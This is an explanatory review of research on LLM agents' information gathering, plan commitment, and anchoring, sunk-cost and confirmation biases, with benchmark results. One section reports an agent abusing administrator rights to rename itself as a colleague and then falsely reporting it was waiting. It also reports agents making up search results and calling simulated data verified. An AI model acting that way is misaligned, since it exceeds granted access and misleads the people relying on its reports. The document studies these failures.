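Three boxes are easy to solve by working backwards, but the number of cases grows quickly. If an agent could run 20 checks, each of which may be not yet run, passed or failed, it would have to plan for about 3.5 billion situations. Krause and Guestrin prove that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Even calculating the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. This is true even in a Naive Bayes model, where a single hidden cause drives several otherwise independent readings, and finding a reliable approximation is hard too. Their efficient method works for chains, such as hourly temperatures at one sensor, in which each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours.

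Analysts usually fall back on what Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call the myopic assumption. They value each test as if it were the last one, even when many more are available. In Weitzman's problem this costs nothing, but in the discounted one it can lead the agent to stop too soon. The table compares the possible courses for probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25:

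| Discount | Commit now | Verify one box, then commit | Verify until certain | Best course | Threshold rule | One-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 | Commit | Commit | Commit |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Commit | Verify | Commit |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | Verify | Verify | Commit |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Verify | Verify | Verify |

The threshold rule makes the agent verify too much when the discount is between 0.5 and about 0.62. The one-step rule makes it commit too early when the discount is between about 0.62 and 0.67, where the first verification is worthwhile only because a second may follow.

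*Selecting Computations* (2012) describes the same tendency in programs that decide how long to compute before acting. A program that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one to change which action looks best. The paper also proves that whenever this one-step policy would compute further, the optimal policy would too. So an agent can trust the one-step calculation when it favours continuing, but should be more careful when it favours stopping.

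In the database example, the check that raises false alarms for 40% of complete copies is worth nothing on its own, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would delete the original straight away. Two such checks that err independently are worth 0.81 together, because if both raise an alarm, the chance of an incomplete copy rises to 28%. That is above the 20% limit, so the agent should keep the original. If running each check subtracts 0.3 from the payoff and the agent runs the second only after an alarm, it still gains about 0.38 on average.

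This matters more in some tasks than in others. Krause and Guestrin compared their exact method with a greedy one, which repeatedly adds whichever observation looks best. In choosing the hours at which to read a temperature sensor, the exact method reduced uncertainty by several percent more when it could take fewer than about half of the readings. With more readings, the two methods chose almost the same hours. But in a task where an expert answered six questions to locate a region of DNA, the exact method made 25% fewer errors.

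Sometimes the agent can work out in advance when more evidence will stop being worthwhile. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a choice between a known reward and an uncertain one that the agent learns about through noisy observations at regular intervals. After j observations, one more can improve the expected reward by at most

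σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The improvement is greatest when the two rewards look equally good, and the limit shrinks with every observation. If σ is 10, each observation costs 1 and collecting the chosen reward costs nothing, the limit falls below 1 after four observations. At that point the agent should decide, even if it still can't tell which reward is better.

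If collecting the reward could cost up to 0.5, the guarantee holds only from the eighth observation, and if it could cost 1 or more, there is no guarantee. This restriction matters in this setting because the agent has to travel to its reward. The agent may also be right to stop much earlier, for instance when the first few observations show a clear difference.

### When looking removes an option

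Free information can't hurt an agent that acts alone, as long as gathering it changes only what the agent knows. But a laboratory test may use up the only sample, and opening a message may send its author a read receipt. In such cases, the agent has to subtract the value of any options it would lose from the value of the information.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 short stories about time travel to test whether language models notice this. The agent can read two or three records of what happened, then travel back once and usually make one change. Under the "info" rule, reading has no side effects. Under the "lock" rule, the agent can no longer change any fact it has read.

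In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head for a parade. There is only a 30% chance that the head was loaded onto the troupe's van, but the agent can go back and load it. The agent must also send the troupe to the right gate, which a public notice names. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. Under the lock rule, the agent should read the notice, skip the photo and load the head, which always works. If it looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that it will see the head still on its stand and then be unable to load it, so its chance of success falls from 100% to 30%. Looking at the photo also has no benefit, because loading the head is the right move whatever the photo shows.

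The stories are small enough for a solver to check every possibility. For each set of records already read, it computes the best achievable chance of success and the chance that remains after each possible next action. The difference between the two is that action's regret. Looking at the photo first has a regret of 0.7.

An agent can't do well just by reading less. In 30 stories the best policy leaves a harmful record unread, in 15 the agent needs a particular record, and in the other 15 a record locks a fact but is still worth reading. In the stories with a harmful record, the best policy succeeds 90% of the time under the lock rule, compared with 66% for never reading and 40% for reading everything.

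Zhang ran five models through each of these 30 stories 12 times per condition. The figures below are for the lock rule, with and without a note under every record. The note warns that reading the record can make some changes impossible. The best policy succeeded 91% of the time on the situations drawn for these runs.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded | Read it, with notes | Succeeded, with notes |
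|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 6% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 70% | 47% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, so the stories weren't too hard for them. They also seemed to understand the lock rule, since Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make the change they needed after seeing a record that blocked it. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed about six times in ten, then read a photo that reduced its chance to three in ten, and never compared the two numbers. Sonnet read the harmful record more often under the lock rule than when reading was harmless (56% against 41%), and Zhang found no explanation for this in its replies.

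The notes didn't mention that each record would lock, so these models could evidently work that out once something prompted them to. They didn't become reluctant to read in general either. When a story also contained a useful record, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet still read it at least 95% of the time. A single reminder placed after the rule removed only a third to a half of their harmful reads.

The exact rates depend heavily on wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's harmful reads rose to 77% and Luna's fell to 25%. The stories are also artificial and spell out the consequences of looking, which real tasks seldom do. Zhang suggests that a warning in each tool's description might work better than one general instruction, but did not test this. Zhang also notes that Kovalenko and Redchych found no measurable effect from similar hints in their own tool-use benchmark.

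## How much of a plan to fix in advance

An agent that has seen enough to start still has to choose how many of its later steps to settle now. A complete plan takes few calls to the model, but it may depend on guesses about things the agent hasn't seen. An agent that plans one step at a time can use everything it has learned so far, but it has to think again at every step and may reach a dead end that a longer plan would have revealed.

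### Leaving the order open

In automated planning, an older branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting point to a goal. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes planners that build a plan by refinement, gradually adding actions and constraints. A least-commitment planner adds a constraint only when it has to. This helps because even four actions have 24 orderings, and a program that searches through complete sequences may try many orderings of the same actions before finding that none works, as the lecture slides *Plan-Space Planning* (Nau, 2004) explain.

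A partial-order plan leaves the order of some actions open. In the standard form, which *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* summarises, it consists of actions, causal links, ordering constraints and bindings. A causal link records that one action supplies a condition that another action needs. A binding fixes what an action applies to, such as which server will hold a copy.

Suppose the database agent has to produce a report comparing the copy with the original, and then end up with the original gone. It has four steps:

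| Step | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The original exists | A copy exists |
| Compare | The original and the copy exist | A comparison report exists |
| Notify | A copy exists | Staff know the new address |
| Delete | Staff know the new address | The original no longer exists |

Causal links run from Copy to Compare and from Copy to Notify, so Copy has to come before both. Another link runs from Notify to Delete. The plan still allows the agent to delete the original before comparing, even though the comparison needs it. Planning researchers call this a threat. A planner can resolve it by moving Delete after the step that needs the original, or before whatever supplied it. The original was there from the start, so only the first option is possible, and the planner adds the constraint that Compare comes before Delete.

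It never has to decide whether Compare or Notify comes first. If the comparison program is busy when the agent needs it, the agent can notify the staff first without making a new plan.

Many researchers came to see least commitment as the most efficient strategy for most planning problems. David Joslin and Martha Pollack examined how far to take it in a 1996 paper, *Is "Early Commitment" in Plan Generation Ever a Good Idea?* Existing planners postponed decisions about order but still decided early which action to use and how to resolve a threat. Joslin and Pollack built a planner, Descartes, that could also postpone those decisions. They found that postponing more decisions was worthwhile, but postponing all of them could be inefficient. One reason early commitment can shorten the search is that each open choice multiplies the number of possible combinations. Ten undecided choices with two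 alternatives each allow 1,024 combinations. Settling one choice halves that number and may expose a contradiction sooner.

A planner that makes a choice too early loses only search time, because it can go back and try another. Once an agent has started carrying out a plan, going back may be impossible.

### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied how firmly an agent should stick to a plan. They used a simulated grid on which holes appear and vanish, and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or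 a better one had appeared.

The rate of change strongly affects whether a plan stays valid. If a hole has a 1% chance of vanishing at each step, a ten-step plan to reach it has about a 90% chance of staying valid. With a 10% chance per step, that falls to about 35%.

Language-model agents check the state of the world about as rarely as bold agents do. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks in plain English and checked every action against a formal model they could not see. In the offline version, a model wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it acted through tools, could query the state of the world at any time, and failed the task at its first impossible action.

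The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks online, while the best offline method solved 78%. The online version should have been no harder, because an agent could fetch the full description with four queries, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents queried the state before only 7.3% of their actions.

Looking too rarely can't be the whole explanation, because the offline planners couldn't look at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the online agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs they seldom checked. Only the agent changes anything in these worlds, so a bold agent would have done well with a sound plan, which the agents tested here didn't have.

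They were also slow to abandon impossible tasks, recognising them as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts across both versions. All four models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are older and lack built-in long reasoning, so newer ones may well do better.

### Filling the gaps with guesses

An agent that can't see everything has to guess some facts to make a complete plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares conservative agents with aggressive ones. The conservative agents plan only as far as the facts they have been told or have observed allow, for instance to the next unexplored room. The aggressive agents guess every missing fact, plan all the way to the goal and replan only when the environment rejects an action.

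Each approach came in two forms. A planner writes the actions itself, while a formalizer writes a formal description of the world and passes it to a conventional planning program.

The first test, Coin Collector, has nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In some runs the aggressive agents also received statistics about the layout, for example that one room is west of another 83% of the time.

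Conservative and aggressive agents solved similar shares of the problems. Without the statistics, the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts and saved few model calls, because their guesses were usually wrong. With the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents, though they still had more failed attempts. A plan that depends on several guesses can fail even when each guess is likely to be right. If a plan needs five independent guesses, each with an 85% chance of being right, all five will be right only 44% of the time.

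The 40% saving doesn't come only from committing to longer plans, since the conservative agents never received the statistics. An agent could use the statistics only to decide which room to explore first, without assuming a whole route. Huang and colleagues left this to future work, so it is unclear how much of the saving it would achieve.

The second test uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. The agent has to move an object between rooms in a five-room house and can use common sense about where people keep things. As in the first test, the conservative planner had fewer failed attempts and the aggressive one made fewer calls. Among the formalizers, however, the aggressive one had fewer failed attempts and also made far fewer calls. Both formalizers failed often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the domain. They ran only two of their three models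 on the main ALFWorld test, so there is less evidence for this exception.

The aggressive formalizers treated the statistics almost as facts, because the formal language makes it hard to say that a connection is only likely. That did little harm here, because Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems. They didn't test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

A compromise worked fairly well for planners. One hybrid started out aggressive and became conservative after a set number of failures. It had fewer failed attempts than the aggressive planner and made almost as few calls. Hybrid formalizers had mixed results, and two had more failed attempts than either pure approach.

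Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive plans when the agent has reliable background knowledge and can recover easily from mistakes, as on a familiar website. They recommend conservative plans when mistakes could do serious harm, as in a laboratory. This seems sensible, but the experiments don't test such harmful mistakes, because a rejected action in their simulators changes nothing. The hybrid in particular learns from its failures, which doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible.

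### Looking up partway through a plan

An agent can make a long plan but carry out only the first few actions before observing the result and planning again. The number of actions between observations is the execution depth. A small depth requires frequent replanning, while a large one lets errors build up as the real situation diverges from what the agent predicted.

In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose how many actions to carry out at a time. Their example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. An agent that always carries out four actions at a time plans to go left three times and then up. It has miscounted, and the third move pushes a box into a corner, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. The adaptive agent makes a single risky push, looks at the result, and then carries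 out longer runs of safe moves.

In each planning round, the agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, writes eight actions and chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before looking again. It has a limited number of rounds, regardless of how many actions it carries out in each. In Sokoban it gets six rounds, so it can take only six actions if it looks after every one, or up to 48 if it carries out all eight each time. During training, it got no reward for success if it ran out of rounds before finishing.

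Li and colleagues compared this with the best fixed depth for each task, chosen after seeing the results:

| Task | Success, adaptive depth | Success, best fixed depth | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 60.9% | 45.3% (3 actions) | 15.6 |
| ScienceWorld, long tasks | 57.4% | 44.3% (8 actions) | 13.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar layouts | 54.3% | 45.7% (4 or 7 actions) | 8.6 |
| Sokoban | 35.9% | 32.8% (8 actions) | 3.1 |

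ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of simple science experiments. The adaptive agent also used fewer planning rounds on average in every setting.

The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the fixed-depth agents reused a model that Li and colleagues had trained with variable depth. On the sliding puzzle, an earlier version of the model reached 48.4% at its best fixed depth, which would reduce the gain to 12.5 points. The gain was smallest in Sokoban, even though mistakes there can be permanent, unlike in the sliding puzzle. The best fixed depth in Sokoban was eight, so the limited number of planning rounds probably mattered more than the risk of acting without new observations.

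An agent may need only a few extra looks if it takes them at the right moments. On ScienceWorld tasks of medium length, the adaptive agent carried out all eight actions in 82.9% of its rounds, yet its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of an agent that always carried out all eight. Li and colleagues can't say which of the shorter runs made the difference, but they argue that if an agent has a probability ρ of reaching a situation where a different depth would raise its chance of success by Δ, changing the depth there raises its overall chance by ρΔ.

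Simply telling a model to choose its own depth is unreliable. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles this way, compared with 43.8% at its best fixed depth. On short ScienceWorld tasks it did worse, at 46.3% against 58.2%.

### When a complete plan is enough

Checking the results after every step is a common default for agents that use tools, but it may be wasteful when the task is clear and the tools are predictable. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that an agent answers by consulting databases or documents, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent can plan the whole job before it knows any of the answers. It looks up Google's headcount, finds Instagram's parent company, looks up that company's headcount and compares the two. As in the partial-order plan, it can research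 the two companies in either order.

Otani and colleagues compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote a full plan and replanned only when a call failed. Accuracy was similar overall, but the step-by-step agents used roughly two to three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini was right 90.1% of the time with a full plan and 91.2% step by step, but working step by step used 4.6 times as many input tokens.

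The averages hide large differences between models. Step-by-step planning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.5% on questions that required searching documents, but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's from 84.5% to 69.1% on another set of database questions. Gemini often got stuck in loops when it worked step by step. On the document questions, it repeated an identical call at least once in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that rewriting the whole remaining plan after a failure prompts the model to change its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes it more likely to try the same thing again.

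These results fit those of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose models also did better when they wrote a complete plan for an environment that did not change. But two features of the question-answering tasks make full plans unusually safe. The agent only looks things up, so a bad plan wastes effort but damages nothing. The agent also replans when a tool returns no valid result, which catches a failed search but not one that returns a plausible wrong answer. If the lookup had returned the wrong parent company, the agent would have carried out the rest of the plan without replanning.

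### Choices that look good one step ahead

Step-by-step planning has another weakness, even when the agent can see everything. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* demonstrates it with questions whose answers lie several links away in a network of facts. The agent starts at something named in the question and repeatedly chooses which link to follow. The paper sets up myopic traps, links that score best when the agent chooses but lead to a poor part of the network.

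They compared four ways of choosing. The single-step method takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the partial routes with the highest total scores, eight by default. Short lookahead simulates two steps for each option before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, searches further ahead. The last column of the table below gives average accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, one of three question sets.

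| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first choice seems to have caused most of the differences between the methods. They performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap.

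Beam search keeps several routes open, but it can still commit too early because it chooses which routes to keep using the same short-sighted scores. Suppose the beam holds eight routes, and the first step offers nine attractive links that score 1 and a dull one that scores 0. Only the dull link leads to the answer. The beam fills up with attractive links and drops the dull one before the agent can see where it leads. A wider beam doesn't help in the worst case, because a problem can always have more attractive links than the beam can hold. Looking one step past the first choice would be enough in this example.

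The proof assumes that a link's score may be unrelated to what comes later. A model whose early scores were better predictors would follow fewer misleading links, so the proof doesn't establish how often beam search fails in practice. In these experiments, beam search still gave more correct answers than the single-step method.

FLARE plans several steps ahead but commits to only one. A language model first proposes a few possible actions. FLARE then simulates many routes, three steps deep by default, and at each point on a route it follows the action with the highest value of

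Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of routes that took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to that state, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations took action a there, and c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours actions that have led to good results, and the second favours actions that have been tried less often. A language model scores the simulated routes by comparing them with one another, and FLARE credits each score to every action on the route. FLARE then carries out the best first action, observes the new state and plans again from there.

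Committing to one action at a time appears to help a little. In ALFWorld, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a similar tree search that committed to its whole plan. But explicit search may not be necessary, since a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%.

Looking a few steps ahead also has limits. If every reward lies just beyond the horizon, the agent has no reason to prefer the right path. In the worst case, an agent that looks k steps ahead on a task of H steps can miss

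⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

full-size rewards, where the brackets mean rounding down. On a 13-step task, an agent that looks three steps ahead could miss three of them. The failures that remained with FLARE were mostly of a different kind. The agent searched too little, went round in circles or stopped before reaching the answer.

The main experiments are also much easier than ordinary agent work. The agent sees its exact position and all the available links, every action has a predictable result, and a route to the answer always exists. The agent sees less in ALFWorld, but the paper uses it only as a check. The models were small or old. The trap experiments used Llama 3.1 8B by default, and the strongest model in the question-answering tests was GPT-4o, so current models may be less short-sighted. Many agents also have no simulator in which to try a deletion or a payment before doing it for real.

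### Plans with branches

An agent that replans can respond to what it happens to see, but it may never go to where the useful information is. A contingent plan deals with this by including different actions for different observations. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a goal behind two doors, one of which is locked at random. Either route takes 10 units of time, and an agent that tries the locked door first needs another 8 to reach the other one, so guessing takes 14 on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and visiting it adds 2, so an agent that checks the switch first takes 12.

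A planner that searches for one fixed sequence of actions has to choose the same door whatever the switch shows, so it counts the visit to the switch as a loss of 2. Replanning later doesn't help, because the agent never goes to the switch. If the plan can branch, the planner can see that the visit is worth making. The value of information is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the agent should check the switch if the detour takes less than 4.

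Letting a plan branch on what the agent observes can't make the best plan slower, and it makes the plan faster only if different observations call for different actions. The same is true of using any other information.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when a plan risks an irreversible outcome, branching helps only if the agent observes something beforehand that changes the best way to continue. Suppose the direct path to a goal takes 10 units of time and crosses thin ice. Halfway across, the agent has a 50% chance of falling through and being stuck until the episode ends at 50. The direct path therefore takes 30 on average, so a detour that takes 20 is better. Adding a branch after the ice doesn't improve the direct path, because an agent that has fallen through can't recover and one that hasn't should keep walking. A branch would be useful if the ice creaked while the agent could still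 turn back.

They tested this with a planner for simulated robots, which uses a learned model to predict what the robot will see. On four tasks where accidents come without warning, removing the branches lowered the success rate by only 1 to 4 points. Making the planner consider one predicted outcome instead of several lowered the success rate by 17.5 to 26.5 points, because a single prediction tends to average the good and bad outcomes, which hides the accident.

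Branching mattered more in the locked-door task. When the planner had a perfect simulator and knew exactly how long each route would take, branching raised its success rate from 59% to 87%. To plan around a future observation, an agent must be able to predict roughly what it might see. With learned predictions, the full method reached only 71%.

For the database agent, the timing condition means the check has to come before the deletion. If the agent checks afterwards, it may still find that records are missing, but it will no longer have the original to restore them from.

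## How language-model agents settle on an early reading

Checking the copy before deleting the original helps only if the agent acts on the result, and agents often don't. Many form a view of the task in the first few steps and keep it even after contrary evidence appears in their history.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations showed that something was wrong, but it never reacted to them.

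### Errors that enter early

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming tasks. In each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, an agent had made a bad decision despite having adequate information. In 25, it had made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran, and in 10, it had misread or dropped an observation. Most of the other errors were garbled handovers between agents or problems with tools.

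In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it.

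In 32 of the 68 runs, the agent already had the contrary evidence when it made the error, so it could have avoided the mistake without waiting or searching further. In 12 runs, agents also failed to ask for a clarification they needed.

Replanning didn't help much. The agent responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but none of these responses fully removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent ended up in the same loop in a different form.

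These figures are rough for several reasons. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no humans have checked how far they would agree with it. Wang and colleagues compared its judgements with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, and when they differed, Claude usually put the origin earlier. The runs also come from older systems, in collections other researchers published in 2025, and most are short. Some of the failures weren't entirely the agents' fault. In one part of the larger collection, a content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

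The sample also contains only failures. If an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered, the run probably succeeded, and Wang and colleagues would not have included it. So the 7 in 68 describes only failed runs, and doesn't mean that agents in general ignore contrary evidence nine times out of ten.

A larger study with human annotators also found early errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line programming agents. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, meaning no later step corrected the error, and half showed a visible sign of it by about step 16. Runs in the whole data set, including successful ones, average about 35 steps, so step 7 is roughly a fifth of the way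 through. Most of the errors were epistemic, meaning they concerned what the agent believed or knew. The seven models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### The first search result

Studies of past runs can show when agents make errors but not why they hold on to them. To find out why, Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the controlled experiments reported in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, and asked ten models questions about them. The models could run keyword searches, which returned up to three titles with snippets, and open one document at a time. Because the people and places were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory.

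The first experiment tests anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. In one question, the agent must find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always shows one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu ran each question twice, once with the wrong name above the right one and once with the order reversed. The agent had three calls in total for searching and opening documents.

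Putting the wrong name first made nine of the ten models choose it more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond so often that even the direction of the effect on it is uncertain.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, with no searching. Order then made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models and a difference of 7.5 points for the other, Qwen3-Next. This suggests that order matters more when an agent has to find its own evidence, but the two set-ups differ in other ways too. A model with all five documents can count three for Ashdown and two for Morrow, while an agent that spends its three calls on one search and two documents may have one source for each name and little besides their order to separate them. Declining to answer could be sensible at that point. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials and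 Opus 5 in 3%.

The models also went wrong at different stages. The table covers the trials in which the wrong name came first. A "correcting document" is one that supports the right answer.

| Model | Opened a correcting document | Wrong name after opening it | Wrong name without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 200 trials | 0% | 43% |
| GLM-5 | 192 of 200 | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175 of 199 | 12% | 100% |
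| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |

Opus 5 made mistakes only when it didn't open the correcting document, which was the case in most trials. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document almost every time and still gave the wrong name in more than two thirds of those trials. An instruction to read more might help Opus 5, but Sol had already read the correcting document. The comparison isn't conclusive because the agents chose which documents to open, so the trials in which Opus 5 opened the correcting document may have differed from the others.

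### Continuing down a dead end

People sometimes persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, and psychologists call it escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations, including the sense that the project is nearly finished and a feeling of personal responsibility for starting it.

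In their second experiment, Xiao and Yu tested for a similar effect in search agents. In one question, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer through the curator's delegation and biography. Another trail starts from the organising committee and leads nowhere. Xiao and Yu filled the agent's history with ten searches along the dead-end trail, as though the agent had made them, and told it to continue. They recorded whether it switched, meaning that at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

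To test whether a long history distracts an agent whatever it contains, Xiao and Yu replaced the dead-end history with ten searches of the same form and nearly the same length that returned only irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next switched in every trial with no history, in 87% with the irrelevant history and in 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and its content accounts for the other 63.5. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches, and MiniMax M2.5 switched every time. Xiao and Yu could not include Fable 5 because its safety filter rejected the invented histories.

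Most of these agents did eventually search in the right place, so the effects are modest, except for Qwen3-Next's. They also don't look much like the human fallacy. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu summarised the same earlier searches in text and described them either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference for any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next had the largest gap, 8 points, but it switched less often when the work was described as the previous assistant's. If the agents were defending their own decisions, authorship should have mattered. They may simply keep searching for names they find in the history.

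*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model was given written scenarios with and without a sentence about money already spent. Adding that sentence shifts people's answers by about 35 points, but it didn't change the model's answers in any version tested. However, the scenarios stated plainly that continuing had poor prospects, whereas a search agent has to work out for itself that a line of search won't lead to an answer.

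Xiao and Yu also let agents reach the dead end on their own, by rigging the first five searches to favour it. This is closer to real use, but the results are hard to interpret because many runs ended before the sixth search. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs reached it, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's. Among the runs that did, every model except Haiku 4.5 switched more than three quarters of the time. Haiku 4.5 switched 49% of the time.

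### A wrong suggestion from the user

The third experiment concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The user asks who wrote a book of tables, guesses the wrong person, and asks the agent to check. Three first-hand records from the time support the right author, and three later records support the wrong one. Xiao and Yu also asked the question without a guess and compared the results.

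The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models Xiao and Yu could compare. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They then used the system prompt to instruct the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to read at least one source for each candidate it had seen. In the table, counter-evidence means documents that support the right author, and all figures are in percentage points.

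| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Drop in finding counter-evidence | Drop in opening it | Accuracy change, told to seek contrary evidence | Accuracy change, told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
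| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. When they could see the guess, they put the guessed name into most of their searches (79% of Luna's, up from 14% without the guess), and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. Part of the effect may come from the search tool, and it might be smaller with a tool that matches by meaning. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. The last three models opened it nearly as often as they did without the guess, but still did worse.

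Sol never adopted the wrong guess in the 66 trials in which it opened counter-evidence, whereas in the first experiment it often gave the wrong name even after opening a correcting document. One possible reason is that first-hand records are visibly better evidence than later ones, while the symposium documents may have looked equally credible. If so, Sol can use a good source once it has found one, and its earlier errors had more to do with choosing between documents that seemed equally credible.

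Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and about two thirds of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. GLM-5 gained 30 points but opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became less accurate. Sonnet 4.6 hadn't needed help and stayed about the same. These were exploratory tests on a few models, but they give some reason to find out where an agent goes wrong before choosing an instruction for it.

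A user's guess is often good evidence, so an agent isn't wrong to give it some weight. Correct guesses generally raised accuracy, by up to 30.5 points. The experiment can't distinguish confirmation bias from trust in the user or a wish to please. Accuracy changed much less when the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, but an agent that knows nothing about a fictional book is unlikely to guess either candidate.

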